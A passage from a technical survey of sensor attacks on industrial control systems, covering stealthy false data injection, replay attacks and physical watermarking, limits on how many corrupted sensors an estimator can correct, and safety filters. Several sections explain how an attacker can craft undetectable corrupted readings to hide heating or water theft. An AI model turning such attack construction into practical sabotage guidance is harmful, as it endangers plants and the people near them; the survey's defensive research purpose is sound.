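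For example, in a chemical reaction that speeds up as it heats, any departure from the target temperature might grow by 10% a minute unless the controller intervenes. The attacker subtracts 0.01 degrees from the thermometer's reading and increases the subtraction by 10% every minute. The false readings follow the same law as a real temperature, so they agree with the model, and the controller holds them at the target. Meanwhile, the true temperature rises above the target by the amount subtracted, about 1 degree after 49 minutes and 10 degrees after 73. Only the initial 0.01-degree shift is inconsistent with the readings from before the attack, and ordinary noise hides it.

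### Replayed readings and secret test signals

All these exact attacks require a good model of the system. A replay attack, such as the one in the early version of Stuxnet, requires much less knowledge because the attacker only plays back recorded readings. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to intruders replaying security videos. *Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* classifies attackers by what they know about a system, what they can read and what they can alter. In these terms, a replay attacker uses access to the readings to make up for knowing little about the system.

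A replayed recording of steady operation usually passes a consistency check because a real, unattacked system produced it. It can fail because the estimator combines the readings with the controller's current commands, which may not fit an old recording. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) gives the conditions under which a replay is feasible. SCADA systems are the networks operators use to monitor and control industrial plants.

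In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a method for exposing replays that engineers now call physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands and keeps the signal secret. Live readings respond to that signal, so a recording made under an older signal won't match it. In a heated room, for example, the controller could toss a coin every minute and add a little heat for heads or reduce it slightly for tails. The thermometer should read slightly higher after heads than after tails. During a replay, the small rises and falls follow the tosses made when the attacker recorded them, and ten old tosses have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten new ones.

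In practice, random noise partly hides the response, so the controller needs a stronger signal or more time to detect it. A stronger signal also disturbs the system more, so *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) evaluates such schemes by how often they detect a replay and how much they degrade control performance.

Simulations in *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) show the trade-off. Without a test signal, control was at its best, but the monitor never detected the replay. A random signal made detection possible but noticeably worsened control. With a carefully designed signal, the monitor detected more replays for the same loss of performance, and designing the controller together with the signal improved detection further. Good design normally requires a model of the system, but *An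 Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that learns the model while the system runs, and proves that the resulting signal converges to the best one.

### Attackers who add to live readings

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this work. In a linear system, whether an undetectable attack exists does not depend on the test signal, and an attacker can design one without knowing what the signal is. The proof uses the fact that the effects of separate inputs on a linear system add up. Call the response to the test signal w(t). The readings under attack are

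w(t) + CAᵗx₀ + a(t)

If a(t) = CAᵗc, the measurement equals w(t) + CAᵗ(x₀ + c), which is what an unattacked system with the same test signal would produce from the starting state x₀ + c. The test signal has the same effect in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell the two apart.

The two results are consistent because they concern different attackers. An attacker who replaces the live readings with replayed ones removes the response to the current test signal, while one who adds false data to the live readings leaves that response in place. Suppose the controller's test signal raises the first pipe's flow from 10 to 10.3, so that the meters read (10.3, 20, 30.3). If the attacker adds 6 to the first and third readings, the control centre receives (16.3, 20, 36.3), which still includes the rise of 0.3 even though the attacker never knew about it. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that "replay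 attacks are not worst-case attacks".

An attacker who wants to cause physical damage can use the same method. Suppose a room loses a tenth of any extra warmth each minute, and the attacker adds enough heat to warm it by 1 degree a minute. The extra warmth is 1 degree after the first minute, 1.9 after the second and 2.71 after the third, and it approaches 10 degrees. The attacker subtracts these amounts from the live readings, which hides the heating and preserves the response to the test signal. Pasqualetti and colleagues designed a similar attack on a model of a city water network with seven pressure sensors. The attacker steals water from a reservoir, falsifies one sensor and adjusts a pump to restore the pressure elsewhere.

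These attackers need accurate knowledge. In the proof, they know the system's equations and its full state at every moment, and they have unlimited computing power. A real attacker may have the equations slightly wrong. If the attacker in the heated room mistakenly thinks that the room loses a fifth of its extra warmth each minute, they subtract only 1.8 degrees after two minutes and 2.44 after three, which leaves 0.1 and then 0.27 degrees of unexplained warmth in the readings. A test signal therefore makes attacks without a model harder, because a recording no longer works, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has an exact model and can change every reading that the attack affects.

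Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, address attackers who know the model and have access to some of the system's inputs and outputs. They show that monitoring the readings alone can fail against such attackers, and propose that the defender act on the system to expose them. If the defender simply adds a signal, the theorem of Pasqualetti and colleagues implies that this can help only where the attacker's knowledge or access is incomplete or poorly used.

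### Grids with nonlinear equations

The proofs above rely on linear equations, but a real grid follows the AC power flow equations, in which power depends on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of angle differences. Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledged that attacks based on the simpler DC model might therefore have limited effect on large grids.

An attacker can still make nonlinear readings consistent with a false state, but the amounts added to the readings have to change with the true state. Suppose one meter reads a quantity x and another reads x². When x is 3, the readings are (3, 9), and the attacker can imitate a value of 4 by adding (1, 7). When x is 5, the same addition gives (6, 32), which no value of x would produce. The attacker would have to add (1, 11) to imitate a value of 6.

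*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, preprint, February 2026) describes the general case geometrically. All the noise-free readings that a grid could physically produce form a curved surface, and the residual measures how far the received readings are from it. An attacker who moves the readings along the surface doesn't increase this distance. In the linear model the surface is flat, and adding Hc moves the readings along it.

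Xiao and Weng then consider an attacker who doesn't know the grid's layout or line data. In their simulations, a neural network learned the shape of the surface from past readings and the general form of the AC equations, then produced altered readings that stayed close to it. They tested grid models with 14 to 200 buses and set the alarm so that about 95% of genuine readings should pass. The altered readings passed 97.0% of the time when the change was smallest and 92.4% when it was 30 times larger, so even the largest changes set off the alarm only slightly more often than genuine readings would.

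Under their theorem, the size of the change makes no difference, but the theorem assumes that the network reproduces past readings exactly. A network trained on a limited number of noisy readings can't do that, which is why, according to Xiao and Weng, larger changes were easier to detect. The pass rate also fell when they reduced the training data from 1,440 sets of readings to 144. In the 14-bus model, the rate dropped sharply once the attacker could alter only a few readings. The simulations weaken one of the practical limits from 2011, the need to know the grid's current configuration, but the attacker still needs a long record of past readings and access to enough meters. Xiao and Weng tested only alarms that check one moment at a time, so their results don't show whether the altered readings would pass a dynamic monitor.

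## How many corrupted sensors an estimator can tolerate

After an alarm, operators know some reading is false, but the controller still needs an estimate of the state. Ideally, the estimator would recover the correct state from the accurate readings, even though nobody knows which ones those are. Whether it can depends on how many sensors are corrupted and how much the others overlap in what they measure.

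### What the estimator knows

Suppose a system has p sensors and an attacker controls at most s of them. As before, this set stays fixed and its sensors may report anything. The estimator knows the matrices A and C and the limit s, but not which sensors the attacker controls. Leaving out noise for now, and the controller's known inputs, the readings are

y(t) = CAᵗx(0) + e(t)

for t from 0 to T − 1, where e(t) is again the corruption. The estimator tries to recover the starting state x(0), and the system's equations then give the present state. Fawzi and colleagues call s corruptions correctable if some method recovers x(0) exactly for every starting state and every attack of this kind. This is a worst-case standard, so a method that usually works doesn't meet it.

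A state is plausible if it can explain all the readings with at most s sensors corrupted. The true state is always plausible, so exact recovery is possible when no other state is plausible.

In the two-pipe example, the readings (16, 20, 30) set off the alarm. Suppose the attacker controls only one meter. If it is the first, the other two meters give flows of 10 and 20. If it is the second, the flows are 16 and 14, and if it is the third, they are 16 and 20. All three states are plausible, and nothing in the readings favors one over the others. The least-squares estimate for these readings, (14, 18), isn't plausible, because all three meters would have to be wrong.

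A fourth meter resolves the ambiguity. Suppose each litre in the first pipe carries one gram of salt and each litre in the second carries two. The new meter measures the salt flowing out of the junction, x₁ + 2x₂, and reads 50. The state (16, 14) would give 44 and the state (16, 20) would give 56, so each now requires two false readings. Only (10, 20) is still plausible, which means the first meter is the corrupted one.

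### The condition and its proof

Fawzi and colleagues prove the general condition, which is that s corruptions are correctable exactly when every nonzero difference between two states shows on more than 2s sensors. A difference z shows on a sensor if the states x and x + z would give that sensor different readings at some step. In the linear model this doesn't depend on x, and z shows on sensor i if the ith entry of CAᵗz is nonzero for at least one t from 0 to T − 1.

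To see why the condition is necessary, suppose some difference z shows on 2s sensors or fewer. Split those sensors into two groups, a and b, with at most s sensors in each, and compare two situations:

- The true state is x. The attacker controls group a and makes its sensors report what they would report if the state were x + z.
- The true state is x + z. The attacker controls group b and makes its sensors report what they would report if the state were x.

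In both situations, group a gives the readings for x + z and group b gives the readings for x. The remaining sensors give the same readings for either state. The estimator receives identical data in both situations, so any answer it gives is wrong in at least one of them. With the three pipe meters, the difference (6, 0) changes the readings of the first meter and the total. The readings (16, 20, 30) could come from true flows of (10, 20) with 6 added to the first meter, or from true flows of (16, 20) with 6 subtracted from the total.

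For the other direction, suppose two different states are both plausible. Each matches the readings of all but at most s sensors, so all but at most 2s sensors have readings that match both. The difference between the states doesn't show on those sensors, so it shows on at most 2s sensors. If every nonzero difference shows on more than 2s sensors, only one state is plausible, and the estimator can find it by testing every possible set of corrupted sensors.

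Collecting readings for longer can help, because a difference that doesn't show on a sensor at first may show on it later. Fawzi and colleagues give an example that works like a turntable carrying five parcels over five scales, moving every parcel to the next scale at each step. After one weighing, each parcel's weight shows on only one scale, so a single false scale can't be corrected or even noticed. After five weighings, every scale has weighed every parcel, and the estimator can correct any two false scales. Collecting readings for more than n steps, where n is the number of quantities in the state, never helps, because the Cayley–Hamilton theorem from linear algebra implies that a difference that hasn't shown on a sensor in n steps never will.

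With three pipe meters, more time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the first pipe's flow again falls by 10% a minute and the attacker's false readings fall at the same rate. The total reading drops from 30 to 29, which rules out (16, 14), but (10, 20) and (16, 20) remain plausible however many more readings the estimator gets.

### Removing sensors

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, express the same condition in terms of observability. They call a system s-sparse observable if its state can still be determined after any s sensors are removed. If two states produce different measurements on only 2s sensors, removing those sensors makes the states indistinguishable. But when every pair of states differs on more than 2s sensors, at least one sensor that distinguishes each pair remains after any 2s are removed. The estimator can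 therefore correct s corruptions exactly when the system is 2s-sparse observable.

Sparse observability is easier to check than the original condition, which covers infinitely many differences. It requires only a finite number of tests, one for each set of sensors an engineer might remove. That number can still be large, since 20 sensors and 5 corruptions give 184,756 sets of 10 to test.

The new version also makes the upper limit obvious. If the attacker controls half the sensors, 2s equals p, so removing 2s sensors leaves none, and no estimator can guarantee the correct state. With four thermometers in one room, for example, two may read 20 degrees and two 25, and either pair could be false. At best, an estimator can correct for one corrupted sensor among four, two among five and nine among 20.

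Fawzi and colleagues prove that a system with randomly chosen entries in A and C reaches this limit with probability 1. But engineers don't choose these entries at random. Most sensors respond to only a small part of the state, so many entries are exactly zero, and such systems can fall far short of the limit.

Suppose a house has three thermometers and its detached garage has two, and the two buildings exchange no heat. Even with five sensors, the estimator can't correct a single corruption, because a difference in the garage temperature shows on only two thermometers and correcting one corruption requires more than two. If one garage thermometer reads 5 degrees and the other reads 12, the three in the house don't help the estimator determine which is right. If the garage were attached and heat passed through the wall in both directions, each temperature would affect how the other changes.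 Every thermometer would then carry information about both temperatures, and the estimator could correct two corruptions.

The same problem appeared in Fawzi and colleagues' 14-bus test grid. The model had 35 sensors, so the upper limit was 17 corruptions. But 34 measured power, which depends only on differences between angles, and just one measured an angle directly. Raising every angle by the same amount changes only that reading. The researchers had to assume that the attacker could not touch this sensor, because the system is unobservable without it.

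A controller can sometimes improve a system's tolerance of corrupted sensors. Fawzi and colleagues consider a plant with a local controller, wired directly to its sensors, and a distant control centre that receives the same readings over links an attacker can reach. The local controller's feedback changes how the state evolves, and therefore how much each reading reveals about it. They prove that if the controller can influence the whole state, it can almost always bring the control centre's tolerance up to the limit while making the plant respond at the speed its designers want. In the house with the detached garage, the controller could make the heating in each building depend partly on the temperature in the other. The method requires the local controller's own readings to be trustworthy.

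### Detection, correction and error-correcting codes

To go unnoticed, an attacker has to make the measurements match some other state, as the additions a = Hc do in a power grid. This requires controlling every sensor whose readings differ between the two states. An estimator can therefore always detect s corrupted sensors if any two states give different readings on more than s sensors, which is equivalent to s-sparse observability. Correcting s corruptions requires 2s-sparse observability.

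*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) explains this factor of two through error-correcting codes, which protect messages against transmission errors. A simple code sends each bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If one bit of 000 flips and 010 arrives, the receiver can detect the error and correct it to 000, the nearest valid message. If two bits flip and 110 arrives, the receiver still detects an error but wrongly corrects it to 111. The two valid messages differ in three places, and this number is called the distance of the code. With distance d, a receiver can detect up to d − 1 errors and correct any number smaller than d/2.

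If we treat the system as an error-correcting code, each sensor's complete record of readings is one symbol, and each starting state corresponds to one valid message. The code's distance is the smallest number of sensors whose records can differ between two different starting states.

| System | Distance | Corruptions it can always detect | Corruptions it can always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pipe meters | 2 | 1 | 0 |
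| Four pipe meters | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Five thermometers, detached garage | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Five thermometers, attached garage | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Five scales, one weighing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five scales, five weighings | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Mishra and colleagues note that this argument also works for nonlinear systems without noise, because it depends only on how many sensors give different readings for two states. The main practical difference from coding is that a code's designer chooses the valid messages, while the physics and the sensor locations determine which measurements are valid in a physical system. An engineer who wants a greater distance usually has to add or move sensors.

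The table also shows why an estimator needs a reliable value for s. Four pipe meters can be used to detect two corruptions or correct one, but not both. Suppose the true flows are 10 and 20, and an attacker who controls the first and third meters changes the readings to (16, 20, 36, 50). An estimator that assumes at most one corruption finds only one plausible state, (16, 20), and wrongly identifies the fourth meter as corrupted. The operator can't tell from the readings that this estimate is wrong. If two meters might be corrupted, the operator should treat these readings as an alarm and not try to correct them.

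### Estimation with noisy sensors

When sensors are noisy, small false readings can pass for noise, so the estimator cannot recover the state exactly, but it can still limit the resulting error.

Suppose three thermometers measure one room, at most one is corrupted, and each uncorrupted thermometer is accurate to within half a degree. A temperature is plausible if at least two thermometers read within half a degree of it. At least one of those two is uncorrupted, so its reading is also within half a degree of the true temperature. Any plausible temperature is therefore within one degree of the truth, whatever false reading the attacker chooses. The attacker can make a temperature plausible that is wrong by the full degree. If the room is at 20 degrees and the uncorrupted thermometers read 19.5 and 20.5, a false reading of 21.5 makes 21 degrees plausible.

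*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) gives a general result of this kind for noise within known bounds. If the system is 2s-sparse observable, the estimation error has an upper limit that depends on the noise and the system but not on the size of the attack. The limit is higher when a few sensors supply most of the information about some part of the state, since an attacker might control those few. Mishra and colleagues note that earlier work on bounded noise, including a 2014 paper by Pajic and others, did not show that its estimators were the best possible.

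Mishra and colleagues study noise that follows a bell curve and has no fixed bound, so a single odd reading might be due to noise rather than corruption. Their method runs a separate Kalman filter, the estimator described in the first section, on every set of p − s sensors. It averages each set's squared residuals over a long period and compares the average with what noise alone would produce. When a set passes this test, the method uses that set's estimate.

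A set that passes may still include a corrupted sensor, so the proof has to show that the set's estimate is accurate anyway. The conference version of the paper, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues' *Secure State Estimation* (2015), explains this for a state that is a single number. With at least 2s + 1 sensors, every set of p − s includes at least one uncorrupted sensor. That sensor's residual is the error in the estimate, multiplied by a constant, plus the sensor's own noise. The attacker can't know this noise in advance, so can't make the error cancel it. Over a long period, the average squared residual is therefore roughly the scaled average squared error plus the variance of the noise. A large error would push this average above the test's limit, so the estimate from a set that passes has a small error.

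For large enough samples, the average squared error is very likely to be at most slightly above that of a Kalman filter using the least informative p − s sensors, all uncorrupted. No method can guarantee better, because an attacker can make the corrupted sensors always report zero, leaving only the other p − s useful even to an estimator that knows which sensors are corrupted. In the long run, the attacker can therefore do little more harm than by switching off the s most useful sensors. For example, if five equally good thermometers are each typically off by half a degree, their average is typically off by 0.22 degrees, and switching off two of them raises that to 0.29 degrees.

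The researchers simulated a system with 20 state variables and five sensors, two of which they corrupted with random signals. Of the ten possible sets of three sensors, only the uncorrupted set passed the test. A random attack is easier to detect than one designed to pass the test, but the proof covers both.

### Finding the state in a reasonable time

The guarantees so far don't limit how long the estimator takes. The most direct method is to find the state that leaves the fewest sensors with a nonzero residual. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if any method can correct s corruptions, this one can too. In its simplest version, the estimator tries one set of sensors after another, and the number of sets grows very quickly, reaching about 4 quadrillion with 60 sensors and 20 corruptions.

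*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem as NP-hard. A fast method for every case would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Working out how many corruptions a given system can tolerate is also hard in general.

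Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose an easier calculation, called a convex relaxation. It finds the state that minimises the total size of the residuals, rather than the number of sensors with a nonzero residual. This total has no false low points where a search might stop too early, so a computer can minimise it efficiently. Because the method doesn't square the residuals, one very large false reading shifts the estimate less than it would with least squares.

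The relaxation is easier to compute, but it sometimes fails when the exact search succeeds, as with the four pipe meters. For the readings (16, 20, 30, 50), the true state (10, 20) leaves residuals of 6, 0, 0 and 0, and the state (16, 17) leaves residuals of 0, 3, −3 and 0. The absolute values add up to 6 in both cases, and no state has a smaller total, so the relaxation doesn't distinguish between the two. The exact search selects the true state because it requires only one corrupted meter instead of two.

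Fawzi and colleagues prove that the relaxation works exactly when, for any difference between two states and any s sensors, the changes on those sensors add up to less than the changes on all the others. Here the difference (6, −3) changes the first meter's reading by 6 and the other three by 3, 3 and 0, which also add up to 6, so the condition fails.

In their simulations of a random system with 20 sensors, the relaxation recovered every starting state when fewer than six sensors were corrupted, although the theoretical limit for almost all systems of that size is nine. In the 14-bus grid model, with the angle sensor protected, it always succeeded with up to four corrupted sensors and succeeded more than 90% of the time with up to 12. These tests used randomly generated attacks, so the success rates don't measure security against an attacker who knows the system and could look for cases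 in which the relaxation fails.

Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues keep the exact search but make it faster with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false choices that meet a list of requirements. The solver picks a set of sensors to treat as uncorrupted, and a least-squares calculation checks whether one state fits all their readings. If none does, the calculation finds a small group of these sensors that can't all be correct, and the solver rules out every set that contains the whole group.

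The first three of the four pipe meters can't all be correct, because 16 and 20 don't add up to 30. At most one meter is corrupted, so it must be one of these three, and the fourth must be accurate. The first, second and fourth meters also conflict, so the third is accurate. The first, third and fourth conflict too, so the second is accurate and the first is corrupted. The method can always find a conflicting group of at most p − 2s + 1 sensors, which is three in this example.

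In simulations with up to 60 sensors, searching for small conflicting groups reduced the number of guesses by a factor of about 50 on average. The answer is still exact when there is no noise, but the worst case remains slow because the problem is NP-hard. Mishra and colleagues used a similar search with noisy readings. With 15 sensors, a third of them corrupted, their search was about ten times faster than trying every set.

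Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues also report that the convex relaxation gave wrong answers in several tests with half the sensors corrupted, but they say no method can reliably recover the state in that case. The four-meter example is better evidence against the relaxation because only the correct answer is plausible there.

### Control without a reliable estimate

A controller only has to keep the system near its target, but if the system is unstable, it usually can't do that without knowing the exact state. In the chemical reaction where any departure from the target temperature grows by 10% a minute, one of the two thermometers may be corrupted. If thermometer A shows the reaction on target and thermometer B shows it 1 degree too hot, either could be correct.

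As long as the attacker keeps the false thermometer on the other possible temperature, the controller receives the same readings in both cases and has to give the same commands. Those commands have the same effect in both cases, so they can't reduce the gap between the two possible temperatures, which grows by 10% a minute and reaches 10.8 degrees after 25 minutes. By then, whatever the controller does, the temperature is at least 5.4 degrees off target in one of the two cases.

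Fawzi and colleagues prove a general version for linear systems. If a controller guarantees that the state approaches zero at a fixed rate despite any s corrupted sensors, and that rate is faster than any part of the system would approach zero without control, then s corruptions are correctable.

The proof is by contradiction. If the corruptions are not correctable, some nonzero starting state can produce the same readings as a starting state of zero. The guarantee requires a system that starts at zero to stay there, so the controller's commands must have no effect on it. A system that starts at the nonzero state produces the same readings, so it receives the same commands, and they have no effect on it either. It therefore changes only at its natural rate, which is slower than the guarantee requires.

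Designers can therefore build an estimator that withstands s corrupted sensors and connect it to an ordinary controller. A more complicated design with the same guarantee would not tolerate more.

The condition on speed is necessary. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a system in which every quantity halves at each step on its own. A controller that does nothing keeps this system stable, even if every sensor is corrupted and nobody can estimate the state. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues mention the related result that an estimator doesn't need to observe the parts of the state that die away by themselves if it only has to become accurate eventually.

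Showkatbakhsh and colleagues let the attacker change up to r of the controller's commands as well as s sensors. They prove that an estimator can recover the state if and only if any p − 2s sensors would be enough to determine it, even if any 2r of the commands were unknown. Unlike sensors, actuators have no general limit requiring that fewer than half be corrupted. If five thermometers measure a room directly and at most two are corrupted, the estimator can find the temperature even when the attacker controls every heater. The controller still can't use those heaters to change the temperature, and Fawzi and colleagues note that in general no controller can guarantee stability when the attacker can also corrupt actuators.

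## Acting safely when too many sensors are corrupted

When an attacker controls more sensors than an estimator can correct for, several states may be plausible at once, and no calculation on the readings can pick out the true one. If the controller's task is to keep the system within limits, such as keeping a drone inside a fence or a reaction below a dangerous temperature, it can still act without knowing the exact state, as long as it finds a command that is safe for every plausible state.

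### Listing the plausible states

Tan and colleagues developed this idea in their 2024 paper on severe sensor attacks. For a system in which at most s of the p sensors are corrupted, their method takes each group of p − s sensors in turn, treats the group as accurate, and lists the states that match all its readings over time. If the readings in a group conflict, the method discards the group. At least one group contains only accurate sensors, so the true state is always on the list.

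If the system is s-sparse observable, each group of p − s sensors determines at most one state, so the list of plausible states is finite. With eight sensors and three corruptions, there are 56 groups of five and therefore at most 56 plausible states. Finding the true state requires the stronger condition of 2s-sparse observability. If the system is not s-sparse observable, some group of p − s sensors leaves part of the state undetermined, and infinitely many states can be plausible.

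### Commands that are safe for every plausible state

Suppose a cart runs on a 10-metre track. One position sensor reads 3 metres, another reads 6, and one of them may be corrupted. A move of 5 metres to the right would take the cart to 8 metres or to 11, which is off the track. Any move between 3 metres left and 4 metres right keeps the cart on the track, whichever sensor is correct.

Tan and colleagues use a stricter rule, called a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach a boundary. If h(x) is the remaining margin in state x, the next margin must satisfy

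h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x(t))

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the cart may use up at most half the remaining distance in one step. From 6 metres it may move at most 2 metres right, and from 3 metres at most 1.5 metres left, so the permitted moves run from 1.5 metres left to 2 metres right. If the driver asks for 3 metres right, the controller moves the cart 2 metres, the nearest permitted distance. Engineers call this component a safety filter, because it passes safe commands through and changes unsafe ones as little as possible.

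There may be no command that satisfies the rule, for example because the plausible states require incompatible commands. In the unstable reaction described earlier, the gap between two plausible temperatures starts at 1 degree and grows by 10% a minute, whatever the controller does. If the safe band is 10 degrees wide, both temperatures can stay inside it for 24 minutes but not for 25. The safety filter can't keep this reaction within the band indefinitely, but it gives the operators time to shut it down.

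The other failure occurs when the set of plausible states is unbounded. If both of the cart's position sensors might be corrupted and only its speedometer is reliable, the cart could be anywhere. No command can guarantee that it stays on the track, although the controller can still enforce a speed limit. In general, the controller can guarantee a safety rule only if the rule doesn't depend on the part of the state that the readings leave undetermined.

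### A simulated vehicle with three false sensors

Tan and colleagues tested the method by simulating a vehicle that can move in any direction on a flat surface. It had eight sensors, two each for its x position, x speed, y position and y speed, and the controller had to keep all four quantities between −4 and 4. The vehicle started at (1, 1, 1, 1). The attacker controlled one sensor for x position, one for x speed and one for y position, and made them report what they would have read if the vehicle had started at (2, 2, 2, 1).

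The estimator found four plausible starting states: (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2, 1), (2, 2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 1). It ruled out an x position of 1 with an x speed of 2, because neither position sensor's readings over time fitted this combination. The controller then chose commands that were safe for all four states, and the vehicle stayed within its limits.

This success depended on the particular attack. The vehicle is only 1-sparse observable, because its x position can't be determined without the two x-position sensors. Even if all eight sensors had been accurate, an estimator that allowed for three corruptions would have had to treat every x position as plausible, since a wrong one contradicts only two sensors. No command could then have satisfied the position limits for all of them. In the simulation, the two x-speed sensors disagreed, and so did the two y-position sensors, so at least one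 sensor in each pair was false. The estimator could therefore allow for only one more false sensor, which ruled out arbitrary x positions because they would have required two.

Tan and colleagues also derive guarantees that hold for every attack and require no sensor readings. If at most one of the vehicle's sensors is corrupted, a false state can differ from the true one only in position. The controller can therefore always enforce limits on speed, but it may not be able to enforce limits on position.

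Checking every group of sensors is slow in a large system. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) calculate a cautious bound on the safety rule directly from the readings instead of listing the states. This is faster, but the resulting filter may reject safe commands.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) added measurement noise and tested the approach on a real drone as well as in simulation. With noise, each plausible state becomes a small region of states, so the filter has to keep an extra margin from the boundary. The paper acknowledges that some attacks leave the drone at risk whatever the controller does. When the filter found no acceptable command, it sent a command to stop moving. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a drone that can hover inside a fence, but an aeroplane has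 no equivalent because it needs forward speed to stay in the air.

### Choosing the value that recurs

Wei Liu claims in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) that an estimator can recover the true state even when half or more of the sensors are corrupted. This would contradict the limit in the previous section.

Liu proves that the true state is among the candidates if the system is s-sparse observable, which agrees with Tan and colleagues, and concludes from this that the state is correctable. But Liu adopts Fawzi and colleagues' definition of correctable, which requires exact recovery, and a list that only contains the true state doesn't meet it. Liu concedes soon afterwards that the estimator can't identify the true state if it appears only once on the list.

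Liu solves this by using smaller groups, of p − s − 1 sensors, and looking for a value that recurs. If p − s sensors are accurate, they form p − s groups of this size, and each gives the true state. This method requires the system to be (s+1)-sparse observable. With five thermometers and three corruptions, each group is a single thermometer. If the readings are 20, 20, 23, 26 and 31 degrees, only 20 recurs, so it is the true temperature.

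The method fails if the false readings agree. Suppose the room is at 20 degrees and the attacker makes all three corrupted thermometers report 25. The readings are 20, 20, 25, 25 and 25, so the false value appears three times and the true value twice. No other method could do better, because a room at 25 degrees with two corrupted thermometers could give the same readings.

If at least half the sensors are corrupted, an attacker can make a false state recur at least as often as the true one in any system that meets Liu's conditions. The attacker picks a false change c in the starting state and adds the corresponding entries of CAᵗc to the corrupted sensors' readings. Every group made up only of corrupted sensors then gives the same false state, and there are at least as many of these groups as there are groups of accurate sensors.

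Liu recognises that the method fails if the false values agree, but argues that this is "very hard" for an attacker to arrange. The attacker would have to know the system's equations, solve for the right false readings, and send them at the right times. But the additions CAᵗc are already a solution. The usual threat model also allows for such an attacker. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021), for example, assumes that the adversary knows the whole system and that the corrupted sensors can cooperate.

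A second method in Liu's preprint checks whether each candidate changes over time as the system's equations predict. This removes erratic false readings, but coordinated ones follow the same equations as real readings and pass the check. Liu also finds that the first method is certain to work when groups of accurate sensors make up more than half of all the groups. This requires more than half the sensors to be accurate, so it doesn't extend the known limit.

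The preprint's tests used unrelated false signals. In one, four of six sensors were corrupted, two with large, slowly changing errors and two with errors that rose and fell in different patterns. The state could be determined from any one sensor, so there were six candidates. The two from accurate sensors matched, and the other four all differed. If the four corrupted sensors had imitated one false state, that state would have appeared four times and the true one twice. In a model of a motor driving two linked masses, with four of seven sensors corrupted, three of the 21 candidates matched and were correct. The second method also found the state with five of six sensors corrupted.

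These tests show that a minority of accurate sensors can be enough when the corrupted ones err independently, because sensors that break in unrelated ways are unlikely to agree on the same false state. But the accurate sensors in the tests had no noise, so their values matched almost exactly. With real sensors, the estimator would need a threshold for how close two values must be to count as a match. False readings can also agree without an attacker. For example, three thermometers mounted beside the same oven share a common-cause error, and a search for recurring values would select their false reading.

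Tan and colleagues' 2025 follow-up also objects to choosing the state with the most votes, because the attacker may have fabricated that state. Its method keeps every state that could still be the true one, and the controller then chooses a safe command.

### Checking suspect sensors against protected ones

Engineers can solve the five-thermometer problem if they know that one particular thermometer is accurate. If this protected thermometer reads 20, the room is at 20 degrees, however many others read 25. In a more complicated system, the protected sensors may not be precise enough to determine the state, but they can narrow the range of possible states.

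In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) use limits on disturbances and noise to expose corrupted sensors. Their method starts from a region that contains the current state and calculates the region the system could be in one step later, given the command and the largest possible disturbance. It represents these regions as zonotopes, many-sided shapes that make the calculations fast. It then uses the protected sensors' readings to narrow the predicted region. If no state in the narrowed region could have produced a suspect sensor's reading, even with the largest possible noise, the sensor must be corrupted.

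Slightly false readings may stay inside the region that contains the true state, so the controller also adds extra commands to its normal ones. In the researchers' model, the attacker knows the system's equations and normal control rule and uses them to simulate what the sensors should read. The simulation doesn't include the extra commands, so the false readings move away from the region.

The researchers simulated a drone whose satellite positioning and LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, were under attack, while its motion sensor and barometer were protected. The attack pushed the drone off its path without setting off an ordinary residual alarm. The method exposed the attack on the satellite receiver 17 steps after the extra commands began and the attack on the LiDAR after 46, or about 2 and 5 seconds. Under a stronger attack, it took 7 and 14 steps. The extra commands could be as large as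 2 metres per second squared in each direction, about a fifth of gravitational acceleration, so exposing the attack noticeably disturbed the flight.

Like the test signals discussed earlier, the extra commands would not expose an attacker who adds a constant error to live readings, but the method would still detect an error too large to fit the region. The method also depends on the protected sensors being accurate. Tian and colleagues choose them using alarm records and prior knowledge of the system. If an attacker had already corrupted one without causing an alarm, the region might exclude the true state, and the method could flag accurate sensors as corrupted.

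### Limiting the error when every sensor is corrupted

Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, consider an attacker who controls every sensor but wants to avoid an alarm. The size of the residual must therefore stay below the alarm threshold ν. The attacker can achieve this by sending the reading that the estimator expects, Cx̂, plus a chosen amount a no larger than ν. For the estimator from the first section, with correction strength K, the error x̃ normally follows

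x̃(t+1) = (A − KC)x̃(t) + w(t) − Kv(t)

where w is the disturbance and v is the sensor noise. Under attack it follows

x̃(t+1) = Ax̃(t) + w(t) − Ka(t)

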